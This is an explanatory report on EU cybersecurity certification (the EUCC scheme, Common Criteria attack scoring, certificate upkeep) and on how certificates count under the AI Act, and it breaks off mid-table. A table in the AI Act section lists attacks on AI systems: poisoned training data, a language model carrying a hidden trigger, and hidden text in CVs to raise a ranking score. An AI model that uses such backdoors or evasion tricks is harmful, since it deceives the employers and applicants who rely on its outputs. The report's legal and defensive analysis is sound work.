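# EU Cybersecurity Act certification schemes as a model for AI certification

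## How the EU creates a cybersecurity certification scheme

Cybersecurity certification is formal confirmation that a product or service meets a published set of security requirements. It exists because buyers cannot judge a product's security themselves. A hospital choosing between two firewalls can compare prices and speeds, but it has no practical way to tell which one an intruder could get through, and both manufacturers will say theirs is safe. If an independent laboratory examines the product under known rules, every buyer can rely on that one examination.

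European countries ran their own certification schemes for years before the EU had one, and a certificate from one country was usually not recognised in another. A manufacturer could therefore have to pay for several evaluations of the same product. The EU passed the Cybersecurity Act (CSA), Regulation (EU) 2019/881, partly to solve this problem. A certificate issued under an EU scheme is valid in every member state. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, allows these certificates to count towards its own cybersecurity requirement.

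The CSA also gave a permanent mandate to the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), which was set up in 2004. ENISA supports governments, runs exercises and publishes threat reports, and since 2019 it has also drafted certification schemes. Laboratories and certification bodies in the member states, not ENISA, test products and issue certificates. A national cybersecurity certification authority in each country supervises them.

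### From work programme to law

A certification scheme is a set of EU rules for one class of product or service. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework* lists what each scheme should specify: the products or services it covers, the requirements they must meet, the type of evaluation (by the maker or a third party) and the intended level of assurance.

The process is meant to start with the Union rolling work programme, in which the Commission sets out where it thinks the EU needs schemes. The Act set a deadline of 28 June 2020 for the first programme, but the Commission published it in early 2024, together with the first finished scheme. According to the Commission's summary, the programme's priorities are digital identity wallets, managed security services, industrial control systems, secure product development and cryptographic mechanisms. AI systems are not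 on that list. The Commission or the member states' certification group can also request a scheme outside the programme in justified cases. Work on the Common Criteria, cloud and 5G schemes all began before there was a programme.

The Commission next asks ENISA to draft the scheme. ENISA sets up an ad hoc working group of outside experts, consults the public and writes a draft, which the Act calls a candidate scheme. ENISA sends the draft to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), made up of the national certification authorities, for an opinion. ENISA must take "utmost account" of the opinion, but the opinion is not binding, and the draft can move forward without one.

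ENISA then sends the candidate scheme to the Commission, which turns it into an implementing act. The Commission adopts this form of secondary legislation after a committee of member-state representatives has voted on the text. Governments therefore get two chances to influence a scheme, first through their technical authorities and then through the committee. The European Parliament has no vote at either point, and some of its members have resented this. Agence Europe reported in *Cybersecurity* that in October 2023 the Parliament's industry committee used an amendment of the CSA to seek more say over schemes, with cloud certification in mind.

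The implementing act for an EU scheme sets the date on which national schemes with the same scope lapse. Without this rule, the EU certificate would add to the national certificates that companies collect instead of replacing them.

### The three assurance levels

Every certificate carries an assurance level of basic, substantial or high. A scheme may offer one or more levels, and the level chosen should reflect the risk of the product's intended use, based on how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do. Article 52 of the Act describes the kind of attacker each level is meant to protect against and sets the minimum evaluation required. Articles 53 and 56 specify who may attest to the result.

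| Level | Risks in view | Minimum evaluation | Who may vouch for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review of the technical documentation | An accredited conformity assessment body, or the maker itself where the scheme allows |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | A check for publicly known vulnerabilities, plus tests that the security functions work correctly | An accredited conformity assessment body |
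| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same check and functional tests, to the state of the art, plus penetration testing | The national certification authority, or a body acting with its approval or delegation |

Only level "high" requires penetration testing, in which evaluators attack the product as a skilled intruder would. At level "basic", reading documents can be enough, so two EU-certified products may have received very different amounts of scrutiny. If a listed activity does not suit a product, the evaluator must substitute an equivalent one.

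Self-assessment is allowed only at level "basic". A manufacturer that uses it issues an "EU statement of conformity" instead of a certificate and takes legal responsibility for the claim. At level "high", a private certification body can issue a certificate only if the national authority approves each certificate in advance or has given the body a general delegation. A scheme can also let only public bodies issue certificates at the two lower levels, but this requires a specific justification.

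Under the Act's definition, an assurance level indicates how thoroughly a product has been evaluated and does not measure how secure it is. A "high" certificate gives a buyer good grounds for believing that the product meets the scheme's requirements. If those requirements leave out some kind of attack, a certificate at any level is no evidence that the product resists it.

Certification under the CSA is voluntary unless another EU law or a national law requires it. Demand for certificates therefore depends on whether buyers ask for them and how other laws use them.

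### One scheme by early 2026

The European Commission adopted the first scheme, the EUCC, in early 2024, and manufacturers could use it from 27 February 2025. It applies the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, to products such as smart cards, firewalls, routers and operating systems. The scheme took 57 months from initiation to adoption, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which evaluates ENISA and the certification framework.

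This scheme should have been easier to create than the others. European bodies had issued Common Criteria certificates for almost 30 years, so ENISA began with a mature standard and laboratories that already knew it.

The cloud scheme, the EUCS, has gone worse, with a dispute over sovereignty requirements, which are rules about where a provider stores data and whether a government outside the EU could access it. Supporters saw these rules as part of security because strong encryption and careful access control may be of little help if a foreign court can order the provider to hand over the data. But the rules also sort providers by nationality, which no laboratory test does, and the large American cloud companies stood to lose. The European Commission describes political pressure from third countries and non-EU industry, and says discussions in the ECCG moved from technical to political questions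 and then stalled. In February 2026, Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) still listed the final draft as pending.

The European Commission described the EUCC as the only adopted scheme in its questions and answers on the reform of the Act, published after January 2026. Schemes for digital identity wallets (apps in which people will carry official identity documents) and for managed security services were under development and "could be adopted soon". Work on the 5G and cloud schemes had stopped but was "expected to resume".

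The 2019 Act did not originally cover managed security services, which are outsourced services that handle an organisation's cybersecurity risks. Adding them was a modest extension of scope, but the EU still had to amend the Act before anyone could adopt a scheme for them. The Council completed this step on 2 December 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts Cyber Solidarity Act*.

### Why it took so long

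The European Commission attributes most of the EUCC's delay to complicated approval procedures, made worse by unclear responsibilities among the participants. It also cites the difficulty of turning draft schemes into legal acts and, for some subjects, a lack of established standards. The pandemic also contributed, because working groups had to move their meetings online. Members of the Stakeholder Cybersecurity Certification Group, the body through which industry and others advise on strategy, felt that the process barely involved them.

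Staffing was another constraint. ENISA struggled to fill specialist posts during a global shortage of IT experts. In 2022 it received an extra €15 million for a programme of practical support to member states, but without a proportional increase in staff. It therefore moved the equivalent of about 10.5 full-time posts from other work and scaled back some activities the following year. The European Commission recommends more stable employment at the agency to reduce turnover and retain expertise. National authorities have the same problem to varying degrees, and smaller member states, unlike larger ones, often cannot send experts to every working group.

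This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Only 13 of the 65 interviews for the supporting study, and 70 of the 209 survey responses, dealt mainly with certification. The Commission is also judging a procedure in which it requests the schemes, chairs the ECCG and adopts the final act. The evaluation covers 2017 to 2023, before the first scheme existed, so it provides no evidence on whether certified products are more secure, though it provides a good deal on how slowly the EU makes schemes.

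### The proposed replacement

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed to repeal and replace the CSA. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Cybersecurity Act 2 or CSA2, would keep the basic design, including assurance levels and voluntary certification, but change how schemes are created.

The proposal's most visible change is that ENISA would normally have to deliver a candidate scheme within 12 months of the Commission's request. The proposal also sets time limits for the ECCG's opinion and for submitting the scheme for adoption, which matter because the Commission blames approval more than drafting for delays. Such deadlines probably help with neglect and unclear responsibilities, but they seem less likely to help in a case like cloud, where governments disagreed about what the scheme was for.

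The second change concerns maintenance. Standards and attack methods change after a scheme becomes law, but the 2019 Act provides for little beyond a periodic evaluation. Under CSA2, ENISA would manage each scheme and be responsible for keeping it up to date. It could also write technical specifications where no suitable standard exists. Fees would pay for part of the maintenance.

CSA2 would also let organisations certify their "cyber posture", the security of the organisation as a whole rather than of something it sells. The main customers would be companies under the NIS2 Directive, which requires organisations in critical sectors to manage cybersecurity risks. A certificate would give them a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would assume they meet the corresponding legal duties unless shown otherwise. The Commission considered making posture certification mandatory for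 essential entities in certain risk scenarios, but chose to make it voluntary. It intends to request a posture scheme once CSA2 is in force.

The fourth change is the Commission's answer to the cloud dispute. According to Cullen International, certification schemes would address only technical risks. Questions about a supplier's ownership and exposure to foreign governments would move to a separate part of CSA2 on supply chains and, for cloud, also to a planned Cloud and AI Development Act. With sovereignty questions handled outside the schemes, the Commission expects the EUCS to reach "a successful conclusion".

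The separation is not complete, however. According to the same document, certification bodies could not certify products or services from high-risk suppliers in mobile networks. A technically excellent router from such a supplier could still be ineligible, so the political judgement comes before the evaluation instead of being part of it. This is still an improvement for the laboratories, which would no longer have to evaluate something they cannot test.

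ENISA would need to grow to do this work. The European Commission estimates the agency's budget at €341 million for 2028 to 2034, or about €49 million a year, which is 81.5% more than in 2025. It also expects to add 118 full-time posts. Only some of this increase is for certification, because ENISA would also issue early warnings, help with ransomware and take on other operational work. The Commission estimates that businesses would save up to €15.3 billion over five years, although the same document elsewhere gives €14.6 billion. These figures cover the whole package, including simpler compliance rules, so they don't measure the value of certification alone. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, approved a resubmitted draft with reservations.

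### Reactions, and where the proposal stands

Industry groups want certification to be less burdensome. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks the EU to make the certification framework "useful", which implies that it still falls short after seven years. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, goes further in its *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026). It wants ENISA to complement national authorities, assessment bodies and standards organisations without duplicating their work. It also wants certification to build on the EU's general approach to product law, with harmonised standards, self-assessment and checks by market authorities. The CSA allows self-assessment only at the lowest assurance level, so this approach would presumably give independent laboratories less work.

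The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, records general support among member states for the direction of the reform, including a more efficient process and keeping certification voluntary. But delegations questioned some of the deadlines and asked for more participation by member states throughout the process. These requests conflict somewhat with the Council's own call for speed in December 2024. More involvement may produce schemes that national authorities trust and apply properly, but it also creates more opportunities for disputes like the one that stopped the cloud scheme.

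Twenty governments sent written comments on the certification chapter, and the Cypriot presidency of the Council planned a compromise text for early June, before Ireland took over the presidency in July. The industry committee leads the work in the Parliament, and the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová is the rapporteur, the member who steers the proposal. Tar (2026) reported in August, in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*, that Gregorová wanted stronger certification at the core of the new law, along with supply-chain safeguards and a larger operational role for ENISA.

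At the start of December 2026, CSA2 was still a proposal, the 2019 Act remained in force, and the hardest bargaining was over supply chains. The Commission had asked for the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns, which could have led to suppliers with ties to those countries being excluded from critical infrastructure. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026), citing Politico, reported that governments had dropped the idea because they feared Chinese retaliation and would look at individual companies instead. Companies such as Huawei could still face restrictions. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that the original proposal gives mobile operators at most 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove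 risky suppliers from 5G* reports that governments want to loosen this deadline.

This bargaining also matters for certification, because the plan to revive the cloud scheme (EUCS) depends on dealing with sovereignty in the supply-chain rules instead. If governments weaken those rules much further, the governments that wanted sovereignty requirements in the EUCS will have less reason to give them up.

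## How a product is evaluated under the EUCC

The EUCC takes its method from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which contain a catalogue of security requirements. Laboratories check each requirement using a companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, the law that created the EUCC, now requires the 2022 editions of both. Certification bodies may issue certificates under the previous editions until the end of 2027.

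This section uses a passport chip as its example because chips and smart cards account for most of the EUCC certificates so far. The chip holds a secret key that helps border officers tell a genuine passport from a copy. An attacker who could read the key could clone the passport.

### The manufacturer's claim

The manufacturer first chooses the target of evaluation, which is the product, or the part of it, that the laboratory will examine. For our chip, the target might be the hardware and a library of cryptographic functions, without the operating system that another company will load later. Evaluators assume that everything outside the target works as the manufacturer describes.

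The manufacturer then writes a security target, the document the laboratory evaluates the chip against. It describes the chip's intended use and the threats it faces, sets objectives for countering those threats, and lists requirements chosen from the Common Criteria catalogue. Functional requirements describe what the chip must do, such as generate unpredictable random numbers or resist physical tampering. Assurance requirements describe the evidence the manufacturer must supply and the checks evaluators must make, including whether they must read the source code.

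A manufacturer that writes its own security target can make the test easy. Protection profiles reduce this problem by setting reusable security requirements for one type of product, so competing companies' chips, for example, must meet the same ones. The EUCC recommends profiles for products including security chips, passports, payment terminals and tachographs (the devices that record truck drivers' hours). In most product categories, though, a manufacturer may write a security target without using a profile. Public bodies can certify profiles, but because so many later evaluations depend on a profile, a private certification body needs the national authority's approval for each one it certifies.

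### Who checks the claim

The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory and applies to a certification body. The laboratory evaluates the product, and the certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. For example, TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, lists a smart-card platform from the chip maker NXP that TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated and a Cisco server-management product that SGS Brightsight evaluated.

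To work at level "high", a laboratory or certification body also needs authorisation from the national authority, which first conducts interviews and reviews at least one pilot project. Experts from certification bodies in other member states then assess each "high" certification body at least every five years.

The laboratory first checks the security target for gaps and contradictions. It then studies the design documents, tests the security functions and looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. For a passport chip, this can mean measuring power consumption while the chip uses its key, or aiming light at the circuit to cause a calculation error. The laboratory records its findings in an evaluation technical report, and the certification body checks that the evidence supports them. ENISA publishes the certificate and a certification report. Since an amendment in December 2025,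 it must also publish the security target, although the manufacturer can remove proprietary details.

A card maker then adds an operating system and a passport application to the chip, and the laboratory evaluates the combination using the chip's results. This composite evaluation avoids a lot of repeated work, but it also means that a flaw in one chip can affect many certificates. The chip's certificate holder therefore has to warn the holders of dependent certificates about potential vulnerabilities.

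### From AVA_VAN to "substantial" and "high"

The Common Criteria have seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which are ready-made packages of assurance requirements and still appear on many certificates. The EUCC bases its own levels on just one part of the standard, AVA_VAN, a five-step scale for how thoroughly evaluators search for exploitable weaknesses and how capable an attacker the product must resist.

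| Step | How evaluators search for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources, such as vulnerability databases | Basic | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | The same, plus an unstructured analysis of the product | Basic | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused analysis of suspicious areas, informed by academic research | Enhanced-Basic | High |
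| AVA_VAN.4 | Planned, methodical analysis of all the design evidence | Moderate | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Methodical analysis, with a stronger attacker in mind | High | High |

There is no "basic" EUCC certificate. The regulation gives no reason for this, but a likely one is that the Cybersecurity Act lets a product reach "basic" through a document review, while every EUCC evaluation must include independent functional testing and a vulnerability assessment. Even the least demanding EUCC evaluation therefore exceeds what "basic" requires. Self-assessment is also banned because, according to the regulation, the European Commission wanted a high level of trust in certified products and concluded that only third parties should assess them.

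AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 have extra conditions. Normally the product must belong to one of two "technical domains", for which European experts have agreed detailed evaluation methods. One covers smart cards and similar devices, including our chip. The other covers hardware in a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals and smart meters. A product outside both domains can qualify through a listed protection profile that has its own evaluation method. If neither route is available, the certification body or laboratory has to justify an exception and propose a method, and the national authority must approve it before anyone can issue a certificate.

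These conditions make sense because two laboratories can only agree on whether a product resists a highly skilled attacker if they agree on which attacks to try and how to rate them. But the conditions also make the top of the scale hard to reach for a new kind of product, which has no history of agreed attacks.

### Scoring an attack

Almost any product will fail against an attacker with unlimited time and money. Evaluators therefore estimate how much effort a successful attack takes and compare this with what the manufacturer claimed. The effort is called attack potential, and the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) measures it by giving points for five factors.

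The last column below gives an example for a network encryption device. An expert breaks it in a week, using specialised equipment and a manual that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. The expert needs less than a day with the device itself, which counts as easy access.

| Factor | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each of the next three months (13 at four months) and 2 more for each of the two after that (17 at six months); 19 for anything longer | 1 |
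| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means the attack is not possible | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

A second table turns the total into a verdict.

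| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Highest step the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The attack scores 15 points, so it requires "Moderate" potential. The device passes AVA_VAN.3, which only requires it to resist "Enhanced-Basic" attackers, but fails AVA_VAN.4. At AVA_VAN.3 the weakness becomes a "residual vulnerability", which evaluators know about but consider out of reach for the assumed attacker.

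The Cybersecurity Act describes level "high" in terms of attackers with significant skills and resources, but AVA_VAN.3 is enough for an EUCC certificate at that level. A product can hold such a certificate even though one expert with the right equipment can break it in a week. Buyers who care about this should check the AVA_VAN number as well as the word "high". If the manufacturer uses an EUCC label, the number must appear on it.

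The score also depends on things outside the product. If someone leaks the restricted manual, the attack's score falls three points to 12, and the same device fails AVA_VAN.3. If someone publishes a program that automates the attack, the points for expertise and time may also disappear. According to the methodology, its values are not mathematically proven, and evaluators may adjust them for particular technologies. It also states that weaknesses which look hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together.

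Evaluators may demonstrate part of an attack and estimate the rest. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that they need not look for attacks harder than the claimed level requires. It also tells them to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before their final report has been reviewed.

Evaluators use a different table for our passport chip. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) divides an attack into identification, where someone develops it and shows that it works, and exploitation, where someone else repeats it on another card using written instructions. Evaluators score each phase and add the points. An attack that takes under a week to develop and under a day to repeat gets two points for time in the first phase and three in the second. If the first attacker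 extracts a master key that all the cards share, the exploitation phase gets no points because the key already works on every other card.

The same document suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and one to three person-months for a composite product on a certified chip. The manufacturer can challenge the score, and if the disagreement isn't resolved, the certification body decides. The score is therefore partly negotiated, but on the basis of stated factors and recorded evidence.

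### After the certificate

An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. A passport can easily remain in use after its chip's certificate expires. Eurosmart (2022), the smart-card industry's trade association, puts the typical lifetime of a passport or identity card at ten years and warns that the security of the chip's software erodes as fraudsters gain skill and better equipment.

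While a certificate is valid, the manufacturer must monitor reports of vulnerabilities and analyse any that might affect the product, using an attack-potential calculation where appropriate. If a vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity, the manufacturer must report it to the certification body or the national authority. If exploiting it would take a stronger attacker than the certificate covers, the vulnerability is residual and the manufacturer keeps monitoring it. Otherwise, the manufacturer must propose a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate. National authorities also check a sample of at least 4% of certificates every year.

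A certificate covers one exact version of a product, so a fixed version is not automatically covered. The manufacturer promises that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. To keep the certificate after a change, the manufacturer submits an analysis of the change's impact, and the certification body classifies the change as minor or major.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), in force since 29 December 2025, defines major and minor changes, which the original regulation did not. A change is major if it may harm the assurance that the certificate expresses; otherwise it is minor. A major change requires a re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. For a minor change, the certification body now adds a maintenance report to the existing file instead of issuing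 a new certificate with the old expiry date, as it previously had to. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page links to guidelines with practical scenarios for telling the two kinds of change apart.

The new rule removes some paperwork but doesn't make security updates easy. The amendment lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, and several minor changes can together count as a major one. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability may therefore have to choose between making its product safer and keeping its certificate up to date.

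The EUCC lets a manufacturer include its patching process in the original evaluation. If the manufacturer later confirms a vulnerability with critical effects, it can release the patch at once and send it to the laboratory within five working days, so that re-evaluation happens in parallel. For a patch outside the target of evaluation, the manufacturer only has to send a report to the certification body. This works for products that change occasionally, but if a product changed every week, the laboratory would always be evaluating a version that customers no longer use.

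The threat can also change while the product stays the same. In that case the laboratory can repeat the vulnerability assessment against current attacks. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

### The certificates so far

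The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI issued the first two EUCC certificates six weeks after the scheme opened in February 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. One was for a Thales tachograph card. ENISA's official list, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, reached 112 certificates in 2026.

About 35 of the first 50 entries on that list are chips, smart cards or software that runs on them, and 12 of these are for electronic travel documents. The rest include smart-meter gateways, network equipment from Nokia, ZTE and H3C, a Hikvision network camera and a program for securely deleting files. None of the 50 descriptions mentions AI. The scheme is open to almost any IT product, but so far it mostly serves the industry that was already using the Common Criteria. This is probably because governments and banks have long asked for certified cards, while few buyers of ordinary software ask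 for a certificate.

### Cost, and flaws in certified products

Common Criteria evaluations usually take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of why evaluations go wrong. The study draws on public documents and Patel's experience as an evaluator at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It describes types of failure but does not estimate how common they are. The US scheme also differs from the EUCC because it requires products to match a protection profile exactly.

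Some of the failures Patel describes are evidence that evaluation works. A manufacturer lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, and the evaluator finds that the device offers nine. A device that supposedly checks digital certificates accepts one that the evaluator has deliberately broken. Manufacturers often copy such claims from an older product's documents without noticing that they are no longer true. A buyer could not find these errors by reading the specifications.

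A product can also be certified even though important parts of it were never tested. A manufacturer can define the target of evaluation so narrowly that it excludes the features customers use most. It can also assign a security function to the product's environment, for example by assuming that the customer's own directory will handle logins, so that nobody tests that function. Each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the laboratory little to evaluate. The certification report should show what was evaluated and what was not, although Patel notes that buyers rarely check this.

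Some products have passed a demanding evaluation and later turned out to have serious flaws. *sec-certs* (2023), an automated analysis of tens of thousands of certification documents, names three such flaws, ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, which allowed attackers to recover private keys from products with high assurance levels. ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017, was a flaw in how a chip maker's software generated RSA keys. The keys had a hidden structure that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one without touching the card. Minerva and TPM-Fail exploited small differences in the time that devices took to produce digital signatures.

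Patel responds to such cases by arguing that a certificate covers less than people think. It applies to one version of a product in one configuration, at one point in time, against the requirements in the product's security target, and does not guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities. This argument is fair when the flaw lies outside the target of evaluation or arrives with a later update, but it is weaker for ROCA, where the chip itself generated defective keys.

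A defender could add that evaluators can only rate attacks they know about or can devise in a few months, and the scoring system partly supports this. On the general table, an attack that takes several experts more than six months to develop gets at least 27 points, enough for the product to pass AVA_VAN.5. Once the experts publish the attack, other people can repeat it with a fraction of the effort. The smart-card rules partly address this problem, because evaluators stop counting the development time of a new type of attack after a date that the certification bodies set. But this doesn't help with an attack that nobody has published yet, and researchers have plenty of time to find one during the life of a ten-year passport.

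Neither reply works well for another of Patel's examples, a certified device for entering PINs. Researchers defeated it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. A paperclip scores zero for equipment, and evaluators of such a device should try attacks that involve physical access to an internal line.

Economists blame failures like this on incentives, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. A strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one, and buyers cannot easily tell their certificates apart. The EUCC's reviews, annual samples and peer assessments are meant to counteract this incentive to be lenient. They seem sensible, but the scheme is too new for anyone to know how well they work.

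*sec-certs* offers some evidence in favour of certification. It identifies security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that what evaluators check makes a difference. However, the correlation may arise because simpler products have both different requirements and fewer flaws. The comparison also covers only certified products, so it cannot establish whether they are safer than similar uncertified ones.

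## What a certificate counts for under the AI Act

An EUCC certificate confirms that a product meets its security target. Whether it also helps the manufacturer comply with a law depends on that law. Under the AI Act, a certificate can count towards only one of the three requirements in Article 15, and no certificate appears to count towards it yet.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. Some are used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as deciding university admissions or judging creditworthiness. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must ensure that the system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle.

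Under the Act, robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance. Article 15(5) also lists weaknesses specific to AI, which the provider must address where appropriate. The examples below concern a program that employers buy to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

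| Named in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | A contractor adds fake personnel records so that the program favours one college |
| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates a pre-trained component used in training | The provider builds on a free language model that contains a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Someone designs an input to make the model err | An applicant hides words in a CV that raise its score |
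| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts information about the training data or the model | A rival sends thousands of queries and uses the answers to copy the model |
| Model flaws | Unclear | Possibly a coding error that an attacker can exploit |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the last entry, "model flaws", is unclear because the term has no established meaning in machine learning. The paper also notes that the Act does not require complete protection, since nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. The provider has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but Article 15 has no equivalent of the Common Criteria's points table to define that level.

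None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A type of system on the market before the relevant date generally does not have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly.

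### Article 42(2), clause by clause

Article 42(2) gives certified systems a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirement, subject to several conditions.

The certificate must cover the high-risk AI system itself. If the applicant-ranking program runs on a server with a certified security chip, the chip's certificate doesn't make the program a certified system. A self-issued statement of conformity also counts, so in principle a provider could obtain the presumption without a laboratory. This isn't possible under the EUCC, which bans self-assessment.

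Article 42(2) covers only certificates from EU schemes under the CSA. A national certificate, or one from the American Common Criteria scheme, does not count even if the evaluation was just as demanding. The article sets no minimum assurance level.

The scheme's reference must also have been published in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. No such reference appears to exist. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, the European Commission's online version of the provision as of 27 July 2026, lists none. The publication there of the regulation that created the EUCC seems unlikely to meet this condition, though a manufacturer might argue that it does. EU product law uses the same wording for standards, where it means a notice that links a particular standard to a particular law.

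Even with a published reference, the presumption would hold only "in so far as" the certificate, or parts of it, cover the requirements of Article 15. Suppose a laboratory certified the ranking program's login, encryption and update mechanism. The provider could rely on the certificate for those functions, but would still have to show how it protects the training data from poisoning. Coverage depends on the security target, which the manufacturer writes, so two providers with certificates under the same scheme and at the same level could get quite different legal benefits.

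### Why robustness is hard to separate

The presumption does not extend to accuracy or robustness. Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity. *Recital 122*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the provision and applies "without prejudice to the requirements related to robustness and accuracy". Recitals are not binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight.

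Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as dividing threats by intention, so that accidents fall under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. But the same weakness in a model can cause both kinds of failure. If an applicant hides text in a CV to raise the score a screening program gives it, that is an adversarial example and a cybersecurity problem. If another applicant uses an unusual template and the program misreads it in the same way, that is a robustness problem. A third applicant might download a template without knowing that someone has hidden text in it. The error and the remedy could be identical in all three cases.

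Machine-learning researchers call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness" and treat it as a branch of robustness rather than cybersecurity. EU policy documents once did much the same. The Commission's expert group put resilience to attack under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the Commission's 2020 white paper kept it with robustness and accuracy. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still uses the older classification, so the Act puts adversarial examples under robustness in one part and under cybersecurity in another.

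The CSA makes this worse because its definition of cybersecurity covers accidental harm as well as attacks. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict between Article 42(2), which relies on CSA certificates and so suggests that the CSA's broad definition applies, and Article 15, which uses a narrower one. Recital 122 probably settles the legal question in favour of the narrower definition, since it keeps robustness out of the presumption. But a practical problem remains. A laboratory might test how the ranking program handles distorted CVs, and the results would be evidence about both robustness and cybersecurity, but the certificate would create a presumption only for cybersecurity.

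The two requirements may also differ in strictness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over an attacker. They also note that researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust reduces its accuracy. If it does, a provider that hardens its system to earn a certificate could make the system less accurate, and buyers would not be able to tell from the certificate.

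### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The 2026 amendment added a second route, in Article 42(3), for AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA, the AI Act treats it as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

Unlike Article 42(2), the new paragraph has no "in so far as" clause, but the limit still applies. Recital 19 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment repeats a rule from Article 12 of the CRA in the AI Act to make it more visible, and that the relationship between the two laws "should not be affected". The product and the manufacturer's processes must therefore still meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the system benefits only as far as the EU declaration of conformity covers the requirements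 of Article 15.

In that declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for its product's compliance. For many products, the manufacturer can sign it without an outside assessment, although the CRA has stricter rules for the classes it calls important or critical. The provider of the ranking program could therefore use this route without a certificate. The route is not open to AI systems in medical devices, because the CRA excludes those devices, which have their own law.

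Article 42(3) has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. The duty it offers a way to meet does not exist yet. Most of the CRA's own obligations also start only in December 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*.

### From an EUCC certificate to the AI Act

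An EUCC certificate could also help indirectly if it counted towards compliance with the CRA, and CRA compliance counted towards compliance with the AI Act. This route would not need a published reference under Article 42(2), but only part of it works today.

| Step | Legal basis | Status |
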